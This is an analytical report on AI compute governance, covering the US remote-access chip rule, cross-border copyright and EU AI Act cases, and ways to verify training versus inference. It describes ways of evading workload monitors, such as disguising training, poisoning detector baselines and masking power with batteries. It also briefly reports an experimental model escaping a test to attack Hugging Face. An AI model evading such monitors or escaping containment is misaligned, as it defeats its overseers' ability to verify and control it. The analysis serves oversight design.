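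BIS also now interprets its 2023 rule as requiring a licence whenever a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power of a data centre of any size, even if the rental is well below the limit. A Chinese developer that rents 700 H100s in a building with 800 would trigger this requirement. To avoid both restrictions, it has to use no more than half of a larger site's computing power, and the other Chinese customers there count towards the same 12,000,000 TPP limit.

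#### Training and inference under the rule

The rule does not distinguish between training and inference. It counts the computing power available to Chinese companies, whatever they use it for, apart from recommendations.

The limit is high enough for a large inference service. At the speed estimated earlier for gpt-oss-120b with 64 users per chip, 758 H100s could handle about 48,500 conversations at once and generate 170 billion tokens a day. But larger models need more chips per user, so a popular Chinese chatbot with customers across Asia could exceed the limit.

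In practice, the rule probably restricts training more than inference, because sites networked for a training run are likely to count as linked, while copies of a model used for inference don't need a connection. A developer could place 500 chips with each of six unconnected operators and serve customers from all of them, as long as no site reached the limit. BIS might not accept this arrangement, because its definition of a link is broad and the copies would share one owner.

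The rule also doesn't restrict a model after training ends. If a Chinese developer trains a model in Malaysia on 700 H100s, or finished one before November 2026, the rule doesn't stop it from sending the weights to Beijing or publishing them. Anyone with the weights can then run them on chips the rule doesn't cover, including Chinese ones.

### Early effects on Chinese developers

The first reports appeared within two weeks and describe plans more than results. Z.ai had intended to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. The model has roughly 3 trillion weights, four times as many as the one Z.ai released instead. A Reuters report of 26 November, carried by The Business Times, cites an unnamed source who said the new rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

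The rule had been in force for only a week, so it can't explain most of the delay up to that point. The same source partly blamed American companies' growing success in blocking distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution separates the two effects in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). ("SI" stands for superintelligence, the US government's new term for AI.) He expects the measures against distillation to slow updates to existing models first, because developers use other models' answers mainly in the later stages of training. Limits on remote access should matter more for the long pre-training runs behind new flagships.

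Moonshot is more exposed because it rents most of its training capacity and prefers foreign providers. It has released a major model about every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that the interval could grow to a year or more if Moonshot lost all its foreign computing power, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe. Moving to Europe would avoid the new licences for shipping chips to South-East Asia, but the limit on rentals applies there too.

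AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that the three companies are moving part of their planned 2027 spending on Nvidia chips and services to Chinese suppliers. Tencent is considering moving as much as half. The companies had not settled the amounts because they were waiting to see how strictly the United States would enforce the rule. The report relies on four unnamed sources, but Tencent's president, Martin Lau, also said publicly that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models.

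Chinese chips can't yet fill the gap. AsiaOne's sources say domestic production falls short of demand. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories, and TSMC has suspended some of their orders for advanced chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether systems built on Huawei's chips can sustain long training runs.

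Beijing has called the rule "economic coercion". Chan expects the American lead to widen at first, while Chinese developers become less vulnerable to later restrictions. If these developers learn to train on Chinese hardware, the United States will lose some of its influence over them, because its licences can cover only chips made with American technology. How soon that might happen is very hard to judge from two weeks of reports, mostly from companies with reasons to exaggerate their difficulties or their resilience.

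### Objections to the rule

Lawyers question whether BIS has the power to regulate the renting of computing capacity at all. The law behind its rules, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, concerns the export and transfer of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale points out that BIS used to advise companies that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would expressly give it this power, but Congress has not passed it.

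BIS bases its argument on the hardware. The rule requires a licence to deliver chips to a data centre or to change what they are used for, much like older controls on what buyers may do with exported goods. This reasoning is strongest for new shipments, because the chips cross a border and BIS can set conditions before they leave. It is weaker when the chips have been in Malaysia for two years and only the customer logging in changes.

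Even more contentiously, BIS maintains that, under its 2023 rule, exports to data centres used mainly by Chinese companies have needed a licence since that year. It urges companies that exported without one to report themselves. National Law Review objects that this makes the ban retroactive. Many companies had relied on BIS's earlier advice, and the 2023 text did not mention remote users. If the dispute goes to court, that advice will make the government's position harder to defend.

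The rule's origin is also unusual. In its announcement, BIS describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write. This suggests disagreement within the government, though it doesn't make the rule unlawful. BIS has to grant the licences.

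Data centre operators outside the United States have a different complaint. A Malaysian operator with Malaysian staff and a Chinese customer may break no local law but still need the US government's permission because of the chips it uses. If it refuses to apply, American suppliers may stop selling to it.

In guidance issued on 1 December, BIS confirmed that some operators already serving Chinese customers above the limit need a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, and that it will decide applications case by case. If it grants most of them, the main effect of the rule will be that the US government learns who is renting chips to whom. If it refuses them, Chinese developers will lose much of the computing power they use abroad. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

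## Which country's law applies to a model trained abroad

Few countries could copy the American export controls, because few make advanced chips or the tools for making them. The rest have to rely on laws that apply within their own borders or to companies that do business there. Such a law can cover training a model, or offering or using it. When a model is trained in one country and offered or used in another, a government may be able to regulate only one of these activities.

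### Where governments could inspect training

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, tried to find out which countries have suitable hardware for each stage. In October 2023, they listed the cloud regions (clusters of linked data centres) of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, and recorded which of five Nvidia chips customers could rent in each region. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of the regions offered at least one of the chips. China had 27 of these and the United States 22.

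They then sorted the countries by the best chip on offer.

| Group | Best chip in the country's cloud regions | Countries | What the government could control through these data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 (2020) or H100 (2023) | 17, including the United States, China, Germany and India | Which models companies train there, and which they run |
| Compute South | V100 (2017) | 13, including Brazil, Malaysia and Switzerland | Mainly which models companies run there |
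| Compute Desert | None of the five | All others | Neither |

The last column is based on an argument about enforcement. A government can inspect a data centre on its own territory or order the operator to stop. To regulate one abroad, it may need the help of another state, which may object. A Compute North country could therefore require an audit of the data and algorithms before a training run begins. By the time the model reaches a Compute South country, training is over, and the government there can mostly only admit or refuse the model.

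The count has large gaps. It counts cloud regions but not the chips in them, and it omits Google's own AI chips, private clusters and public supercomputers. Switzerland is in the Compute South because its cloud regions offered only V100s, yet Apertus was trained there on a public supercomputer. The groups also go out of date quickly. Malaysia had only V100s in this count, but less than a year and a half later the four Chinese engineers trained their model there on much better chips. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has since extended the method, but its *AI compute* notes that cloud companies still don't disclose their detailed capacity.

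A data centre's location also doesn't determine who has power over it. As Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out, a 2018 US law lets American investigators demand data from American companies wherever the companies store it. A government may also have influence without having training chips. Many developers are within US jurisdiction, and the European Union has a market that developers want to sell to.

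### Getty Images v Stability AI

Copyright is a good test case for the difference between training and use. Developers copy works to train a model, and the weights may still contain some of those works when the model is used in another country. Copyright is territorial, so a claim under UK copyright law requires an infringing act in the United Kingdom.

Getty Images, a photo agency, accused Stability AI of copying 12 million of its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability replied that the training had run on Amazon's computers outside the United Kingdom. Mondaq's guide *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that some of Stability's staff worked in Britain, so Getty hoped to show that some of the copying had happened there. But Stability had kept few records, and its witnesses testified fairly convincingly that nobody had needed to download the training images to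 British machines. Getty dropped the training claim during the trial in June 2025, so the court never decided whether training on copyright works without a licence is lawful.

That left a claim about the finished weights, which people in Britain could download. British law prohibits importing an "infringing copy", and for goods made abroad the test is whether making the article in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Importers of pirated DVDs therefore can't defend themselves by showing that a foreign factory pressed the discs. Getty argued that the same applied to Stable Diffusion, because training it in Britain would have involved copying Getty's pictures there.

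On 4 November 2025, Justice Joanna Smith accepted part of this argument. She held that an "article" can be intangible, so a file of weights can qualify. But she rejected the claim because an infringing copy has to contain a copy or have contained one. According to Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images*, she found that the model does not "store or reproduce any Copyright Works (and has never done so)". So a developer can use infringing copies to make something that is not itself an infringing copy.

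The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that British copyright law will not apply to companies that train their models abroad. That is a fair reading of the judgment, but a claimant with better evidence might prove that some copying took place in Britain, and a model that did store protected works might count as an infringing copy.

The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. Getty argues that an article can be an infringing copy without containing a copy. Tobitt (2025) quotes the judge as saying that the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and for software generally. The case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026, and on 23 November Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still described the appeal as current.

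If Getty wins, bringing weights into Britain may become riskier than leaving them abroad. A British company that downloads a model imports a file, but one that uses a model hosted in Virginia receives only answers, so it is much harder to argue that anyone has imported the weights. British law would then give developers a reason to prefer hosted inference.

### GEMA v OpenAI

A week after the Getty judgment, a court in Munich found that weights can contain copies. GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers, songwriters and publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT reproduced much of the text when given simple requests, such as for a song's chorus. Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling of the Munich Regional Court* reports that the court found the lyrics too long and complex to have been reproduced by coincidence. It concluded that the model had memorised them,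 and that this met the EU's legal definition of a copy even though GEMA couldn't identify which weights held the words.

EU law has an exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them by computer. The Munich court held that the exception clearly didn't cover memorised lyrics. It ordered OpenAI to stop the infringement and disclose information, and left the amount of damages for later. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026). Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

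The findings in Getty and GEMA can both be right, because models memorise unevenly. In Getty, the London judge found that Stable Diffusion stored none of the pictures at issue, while in GEMA, the Munich court had lyrics that came out nearly word for word. The training text for the larger Apertus model took up about 450 times as much space as its weights, so the weights can't contain most of it. But the lyrics of each of the nine songs take up only a few kilobytes, and models are especially likely to memorise text that appears on many websites.

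If memorised lyrics in a model's weights are a copy, as the Munich court reasoned, a German company that downloads those weights makes another copy on its own disk. OpenAI can block requests for lyrics on its servers, but a company that runs an open-weight model locally might itself be liable for the lyrics.

#### Training in the United States before a German court

In July 2026, the same Munich court went further in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. GEMA sued over six works, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno had trained its model in the United States on recordings taken from YouTube, and argued that a German court had no jurisdiction over the training.

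The court took jurisdiction anyway. It relied on a special German rule for collecting societies such as GEMA, according to *Münchner Gericht schützt Musiker gegen KI-Nutzung*, a report by the news agency dpa-AFX. As the court reads the rule, a society that sues where one infringement took place can add infringements from elsewhere. The court then applied American law to the American training and rejected Suno's defence of "fair use", the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. The court reasoned, among other things, that Suno had got around YouTube's download protection and used the music commercially.

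The ruling is not final, and a photographer or novelist who sues alone can't use the rule for collecting societies. Still, the ruling shows that a court can sometimes hear a case against a developer that trained its model abroad, though it may have to apply the law of the country where the training took place.

The EU's Court of Justice may soon settle part of the dispute. On 3 November 2026, one of its advocates general, whose advice does not bind the court, gave an opinion in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*, the advocate general found that chatbots may infringe publishers' rights when they reuse press articles in real time. This finding concerns the model's answers, which reach European users wherever the developer trained the model.

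Claimants are already choosing which country to sue in. Axel Scheffler, who lives in Britain and illustrated the children's book *The Gruffalo*, has threatened to sue AI companies over generated pictures of the character. Legal 500 reports that he has proposed suing in Germany.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, regardless of where the developer is based or where the copying took place. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. A developer can place one on the market by offering it as a hosted service, a download or a physical copy. The Act also covers AI systems that run outside the EU if people use their output inside it.

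The EU AI Act requires developers to document their models, inform companies that build on them, publish a summary of the training content, and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must respect opt-outs by copyright owners who don't want others to mine their works. Recital 106, part of the Act's preamble, extends the copyright duty to every developer on the EU market "regardless of the jurisdiction" where it trained the model, so that developers don't gain an advantage by training under weaker copyright rules.

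This controls developers less directly than copyright does. A recital helps courts interpret a law but can't create a duty on its own, so a developer could challenge how broadly this one applies. The Act also doesn't make copying in Virginia an infringement of French copyright. The European Commission can fine a developer that has no adequate policy, but the Act gives an agency like Getty no right to damages.

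#### The 10²⁵ FLOP presumption

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks. It also has to test the model for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the weights from theft. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such risks, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

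Training the larger Apertus model took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the first version and about 8.4 × 10²³ more for version 1.5. The total of 7.1 × 10²⁴ is below the threshold, as is the estimate for gpt-oss-120b. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is at least nine times the threshold. Ansari lists the presumption as in force in September 2026 and notes that it does not mention inference. A model trained with less compute than the threshold therefore stays below it, however many people use the model and however long it reasons.

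#### Open weights and modified models

Developers of open-weight models are exempt from writing documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, provided the licence is free and open-source and the model is not classed as having systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission excludes licences that restrict commercial use, so a model can be free to download, as Alibaba's largest Qwen model is, without qualifying for the exemption.

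A recipient that trains a model further may become the "provider" of the modified version, the Act's term for the party responsible for it. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original. For the first Apertus model, the threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Further training for version 1.5 used 13 per cent of the original computing power, so another company could have done the same work without becoming the provider. If the original figure is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others.

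A company that exceeds the threshold is responsible only for its modification, unless the original model has systemic risk. In that case, the company takes on all the duties that apply to such models.

This rule is easy to apply, but it depends more on the amount of training than on how dangerous the result is. Someone could remove a model's safeguards with as little training as the attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used and stay far below the threshold. Other laws may still apply to what that person does with the model.

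The guidelines also cover models whose developers clearly exclude the EU from distribution. If another company builds such a model into a product for the EU market, that company counts as the model's provider. European regulators can then hold the company responsible, though it may know little about how the model was trained.

### European data-protection guidance

A recipient can also inherit a data-protection problem from a model's training. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data-protection regulators, issued an opinion on models developed with unlawfully processed personal data. As in the copyright cases, much depends on what remains of that data in the weights.

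Suppose a hospital in Lyon downloads a model whose American developer unlawfully collected medical posts from internet forums. If someone could extract personal data from the weights with reasonable effort, the hospital is processing that data when it runs the model. The Board expects the hospital to appropriately assess how the developer obtained the data, including whether a court or regulator has found a violation. If the hospital ignores such a finding, it may be breaking the law itself.

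If the developer has made the model anonymous, the earlier violation should not affect the hospital's use of it, though the hospital still has to handle its patients' prompts lawfully. But anonymity is a demanding standard, because the chance of extracting personal data from the model, through ordinary questions or a deliberate attack, has to be insignificant. Hospitals can test a model for leaks, but few could repeat the tests a developer or regulator might run, so in practice they will depend heavily on the developer's documentation.

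### China's rules for public services

China's main rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They don't cover companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public there. The rules can therefore apply to a public chatbot but not to a factory design office that uses the same model internally.

In China, providers of AI services to the public are responsible for what their models generate, and those whose services could influence public opinion have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. For training, providers have to use data and base models from lawful sources, even if someone else trained the base model. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other bodies block it.

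These rules can also affect users abroad. A developer that wants to offer its model in China has a reason to train it to avoid forbidden topics, and the effects of that training stay in the weights that people elsewhere download. This probably explains some of the censorship that CAISI found in Chinese open-weight models, although any particular refusal may not have been legally required.

| Rules | What brings a model under them | Does it matter where the developer trained it? |
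|---|---|---|
| British copyright, after Getty | Copying in the UK, or importing an article that contains or once contained a copy | Yes |
| German copyright, after GEMA | Memorised works in the weights, or their reproduction in answers | Less, if the works remain in the model |
| EU AI Act | Placing the model on the EU market | No |
| EU data protection | Processing personal data, including any left in the weights | Less, if the data remain in the model |
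| China's generative AI rules | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | No, but the base model must come from a lawful source |

### What a regulator can order once the weights have arrived

Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers work well against a company with European customers and offices, but a foreign laboratory that earns nothing in Europe can more easily ignore a fine. Most foreign developers need a representative in the EU, but those that qualify for the open-source exemption do not.

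Even a cooperative developer can't recall open weights, but the regulator can take action against websites that distribute the model and companies that host it within its territory. Such action makes the model harder to find, and it stops services offered to the public more effectively than private use.

The recipient of a model is often the easiest party for regulators to reach. The European Data Protection Board says regulators can order the deletion of a model developed with unlawfully processed data if milder measures are not enough. The hospital in Lyon would probably comply with such an order, because it has a known address, a budget and a legal department. It would then have to find another model, even though the American developer caused the problem.

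Rules are harder to enforce against thousands of private users, because a regulator doesn't know who they are and each can copy the file before deleting it. Legal 500 describes a similar problem for copyright owners, who could in theory sue a model's users instead of its developer abroad. There may be so many users that enforcing a judgment is practically impossible, and most have little money to pay damages.

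Italy's 2025 order against DeepSeek applied only to data that DeepSeek processed. An Italian company running the downloaded weights on its own machine sent no data to DeepSeek, so the order had no effect on that copy. To stop the company from using the model, the regulator would have needed grounds for an order against the company.

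## The case for supervising training and letting inference spread

A regulator that can't find every copy of a model could instead watch the few places that produce new models. Governments would inspect training, test each model before release, and then let users such as newsrooms, hospitals and ministries run it locally without licences, locks or remote switches.

### The argument and its conditions

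The argument has four premises:

1. Training a leading model takes so many chips and so much electricity that governments can find the site.
2. Training settles what the model can do, including anything dangerous.
3. Inspectors can discover dangerous abilities before the weights leave the site.
4. Sites that only run models can't give them new abilities.

Sastry and colleagues gave an early form of the argument in 2024. As Ansari summarises this line of thought, authorities can detect large computing installations, deny people access to chips, and count the operations a training run needs. It is much harder to do the same with an algorithm or a copied file. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the division of computing power between training and inference among the things governments can verify now or soon.

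The case also depends on which models people have already trained. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) warn that once a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control inference as well. They considered the models of 2025 safe enough to leave in use, but that is harder to assume of newer ones. Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

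### A joint project and a draft treaty

In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium, a jointly run training project. Member states would support a single, highly secure institution, the only one allowed to develop advanced general-purpose AI. Everyone else would observe a moratorium on such work but could still build narrow models, for example to read medical scans. Belfield's plan, which Ansari reviews, has fewer members. The United States and its allies would develop leading models in partnership with companies. The plan also includes an international inspection agency and an agreement on chips modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

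Scher and colleagues at MIRI would stop leading-edge training until researchers know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. Their draft treaty sorts training runs by size.

| Training run | Treatment under the draft | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | The larger Apertus model, 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned | The larger Apertus 1.5, 8.4 × 10²³ |
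| Any other run above 10²² FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | The recent model for Indian languages, about 6 × 10²² at 30 per cent of peak speed |
| Less than 10²² FLOP | Free | The fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance*, about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |

These limits apply to new training. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and people could keep using them. Many of these models have published weights, and the draft accepts that nobody could prevent their use.

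The draft also limits where inference can happen. Any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Below that limit, owners could run what they liked. Sixteen H100s can hold 16 copies of gpt-oss-120b and serve about 1,000 conversations at once, enough for a large company. But Nvidia ran Kimi K3 on a server with eight B300 chips, which has a TPP of 432,000, above the limit of 253,184. A ministry that wanted to run the largest open-weight models would therefore have to accept inspectors.

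At 30 per cent of its peak speed, a cluster just under the limit would need 24 days to reach 10²² FLOP, eight months to reach 10²³ and nearly seven years to reach 10²⁴. The draft relies on this slowness to make large secret runs impractical.

### Can governments still find the training?

Kryś and colleagues put the power demand of the largest training runs in 2025 at well above 100 megawatts, which is about what 80,000 households use. A single site of that size is hard to hide. But developers have already divided training between data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, and newer methods let them use smaller sites that are farther apart.

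Ordinary training combines the corrections from all chips after every batch. In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model on different text for many steps. The sites then combine their changes and continue from the result. According to Kryś and colleagues, this can reduce the number of exchanges by a factor of up to 500, so ordinary internet connections may be fast enough.

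Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used this approach for INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights trained on machines on several continents. The machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. If each machine sent two bytes per weight every time, or 20 gigabytes, it would average 70 megabits a second, which a good household connection can carry.

Seven secret clusters, each just under the draft treaty's limit, could together perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a year at 30 per cent of peak speed. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so the chips would cost $3.5 million. The draft forbids joining clusters in this way, but inspectors would first have to notice. They would be more likely to notice a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would need about 670 such clusters and $330 million worth of chips to finish in a year.

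These figures assume that scattered training is as efficient as training in one place. So far, models trained this way have scored below others of similar size. Kryś and colleagues say this is partly because the developers mainly wanted to show that the method works. They also point out that scattered training needs just as many operations, and that large companies can adopt any improvement themselves. Scattered training therefore weakens the assumption that governments can find a training site more than the assumption that leading models need a great many chips.

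Better algorithms are a slower threat to detection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given ability are divided by three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² FLOP could match a run of 10²⁴ today, and the monitoring limits would have to fall too. Eventually, governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if possible. Their draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, which makes it far more intrusive than a rule about data centres.

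### Does testing at the training site find every danger?

A model can do things after release that it didn't do in testing, even if nobody changes its weights. Suppose it solves a dangerous programming task in 1 per cent of attempts. A tester who makes ten attempts will probably see no success, while a user who can check answers automatically can make hundreds of attempts and keep one that works.

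Longer reasoning has a similar effect. In MIRI's comparison, reasoning models with a tenth of the training needed about 14 times as many tokens to get the same score. If that ratio held for another factor of ten, a model with a hundredth of the training would need about 200 times as many tokens. That would be far too expensive for answering every customer's question, but someone planning a single attack might be willing to pay for it.

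In *Beyond Training*, Ansari cites four ways to get around legal thresholds based on training compute. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or spend more computing power on inference, which requires no further training.

Ord's work on inference scaling offers a partial reply. If a dangerous ability depends on a lot of inference, a thief with a copy of the weights and one laptop can't make much use of it. Governments could then supervise only large inference sites. This helps against individuals and small groups, but not against a state or company with thousands of chips. It also means supervising some inference, which supervising training was supposed to make unnecessary.

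Tools and surrounding software can also add abilities. GTG-1002's software broke each attack into small tasks and gave them to many copies of Claude. A test of one copy answering one question would have missed much of what that system could do. Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves. A fine-tuning attack like those in *Deep Ignorance* needs only about a thousandth of the computing power at which the draft treaty's monitoring begins.

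Testers can anticipate some of this. They can give the model good tools, let it reason for a long time, and fine-tune it to remove its refusals before they measure what it can do. They can also require a safety margin. But weights may stay in use for years while other people's tools improve, and testers can't recall a published copy if their estimate turns out to be too low.

Testing can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. Its weights had not been released, so inspecting models before release is not enough unless the test site can also contain them.

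### Can sites that run models create new abilities?

A site that only runs models can produce training data for a smaller model elsewhere, and training on that data can take little compute. The suspected distillation of Claude may have yielded about 100 billion tokens. Training a 9-billion-parameter model on all of them would take 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half of what the draft treaty would allow without approval.

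Distillation mostly copies abilities that the teacher already has. If inspectors have approved the teacher's weights for publication, a less capable copy may add little risk. The risk is greater when the teacher is a hosted or sealed model that was approved partly because of its safeguards, since the student can be run without them.

#### INTELLECT-2

Reinforcement learning can improve a model beyond what a teacher shows it, and much of the work is inference. Prime Intellect showed in 2025 that strangers' machines can do the inference. It made INTELLECT-2 by further training QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters.

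A central group of machines held the current weights. It sent copies through relay servers to contributors around the world, whose machines attempted mathematics and programming problems. Software scored the answers. Because a contributor might cheat by running a smaller model, other machines checked a compact record of the model's intermediate calculations. The central group then used the scores to update the weights and sent out a new copy.

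Contributors generated answers with slightly outdated weights while the central group worked on the next version, so neither had to wait for the other. Prime Intellect reported that sending the 62-gigabyte file of weights took about 14 minutes on average. Generating the answers took roughly four times as much computing power as updating the weights, so only about a fifth of the computing had to happen in the central group.

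The score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose modestly, from 76.6 to 78.8 per cent, a gain of less than one question out of 30. Kryś and colleagues mention a later comparison in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the cause may be reinforcement learning more generally. The project is good evidence that developers can distribute this work, but it does little to show that doing so already produces much more capable models.

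An inspector who visited one of the contributors would have found a machine that ran a model and never changed its weights. A rule that exempts such machines would miss most of the computation. The more revealing sign is that each machine keeps receiving new weights. If a site could receive only 100 kilobytes a second, a 62-gigabyte update would take a week instead of 14 minutes. The developer could respond by training only a small set of LoRA weights. A 100-megabyte update would arrive in 17 minutes, but the training would change less of the model.

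### How an inspector could recognise inference

Proposals for checking a government's claim that a data centre only runs finished models use the chips' power draw, the traffic between them, and the answers they produce. The size of the jobs is not enough to go on. Training usually occupies thousands of chips for many days, but Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements*, a survey for MIRI, note that a state could divide a large job into several that look harmless.

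#### Power

The speed of the weight update at the end of a training step depends mostly on memory speed, so the chip's arithmetic units have less to do and its power draw dips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 to look for such signs. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 open-weight models, did other calculations or sat idle. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

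They then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. The classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time, even without examples of the disguise being tested. The most successful disguise mixed a lot of real inference with occasional updates to LoRA weights, which reduced detection to between 48 and 88 per cent. Adding a rule to check for the dip in power raised this to at least 98 per cent.

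An outside sensor is harder to fool than the chip's own readings, because the operator controls the software that reports those readings. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used self-reported readings from nine types of chip and classified undisguised work with 100 per cent accuracy, but Gargiulo and Kulp report that its accuracy fell to 43 per cent on the hardest disguise.

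Inspectors may not need to know in advance every way of disguising training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded an H200's supply current while the chip was idle or running a small model, and trained a detector to flag anything that looked different. The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but at that rate a site with 10,000 chips would have over 1,100 an hour.

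The weak point is the recording of permitted work. Kimpson found that if an operator secretly trained while inspectors were making the recording, the monitor could later fail to flag training. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold stopped the monitor from detecting one kind of hidden training. It still detected ordinary training, so inspectors who tested it with an obvious example would have thought it was working.

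Metering a building's power supply would be much simpler than putting a sensor on every chip. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a steady load near the equipment's maximum for days or months, while demand for inference rises and falls with users' daily and weekly routines. During training, the chips also pause their calculations about once a second to exchange corrections, which makes the whole site's power draw drop.

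Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote software that follows this rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the software caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with only two meter readings a second. The best disguise varied the amount of work in each step so widely that the rhythm became hard to follow. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but the software still caught 87 per cent of these runs when it had a full day of data.

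That study used only simulated power data, and its model of inference has not been checked against a real site. An operator could also install batteries that charge and discharge in time with the chips, so that the meter shows a constant load. Inspectors would then have to put a meter between the batteries and the chips. Honest operators may also set off false alarms, because processing documents in large batches can produce a rhythm similar to that of training.

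#### Traffic between chips

The exchanges that cause the dips in power are also visible in network traffic. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) measured regular bursts and pauses while chips trained a model with 145 billion weights. Inference mostly involves smaller messages, according to *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025).

The closest experiment to an inspection tested an easier task than telling training from inference. *LLMPrism* (2025) describes software that used the traffic in five training jobs, each on 1,024 chips, to work out how the chips had divided the work. It classified the connections with 96 per cent accuracy from a minute of data, and 100 per cent after removing noise. But the researchers already knew that all five jobs were training, so these figures don't show how often the software would mistake inference for training or the reverse.

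Inspectors could limit the traffic instead of interpreting it. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* explains that this requires information only about the traffic's amount and speed, so operators wouldn't have to reveal its content. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a forum post, suggests replacing the fast cables between racks with ordinary ones that carry 100 megabytes a second, or using devices on the cables to verify a lower limit of 100 kilobytes a second.

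Low-communication training could continue at the higher of those speeds. A model with 70 billion weights has about 140 gigabytes of corrections to exchange, which would take 23 minutes at 100 megabytes a second, less than the interval between INTELLECT-1's exchanges. At 100 kilobytes a second, one exchange would take 16 days, but text would still get through at about 25,000 tokens a second. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, likewise warn that newer training methods undermine limits on connections, and recommend also limiting total computation.

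Slow cables between racks also don't prevent training inside a rack. A rack of 72 B200 chips running at 30 per cent of peak speed could perform 10²³ FLOP in 24 days. That is too little to train a leading model from scratch but enough for extensive fine-tuning.

#### Re-running logged answers

An operator could keep a log of every prompt and answer, and inspectors could rerun a random sample on machines they trust. If 1 per cent of the logged answers were false, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

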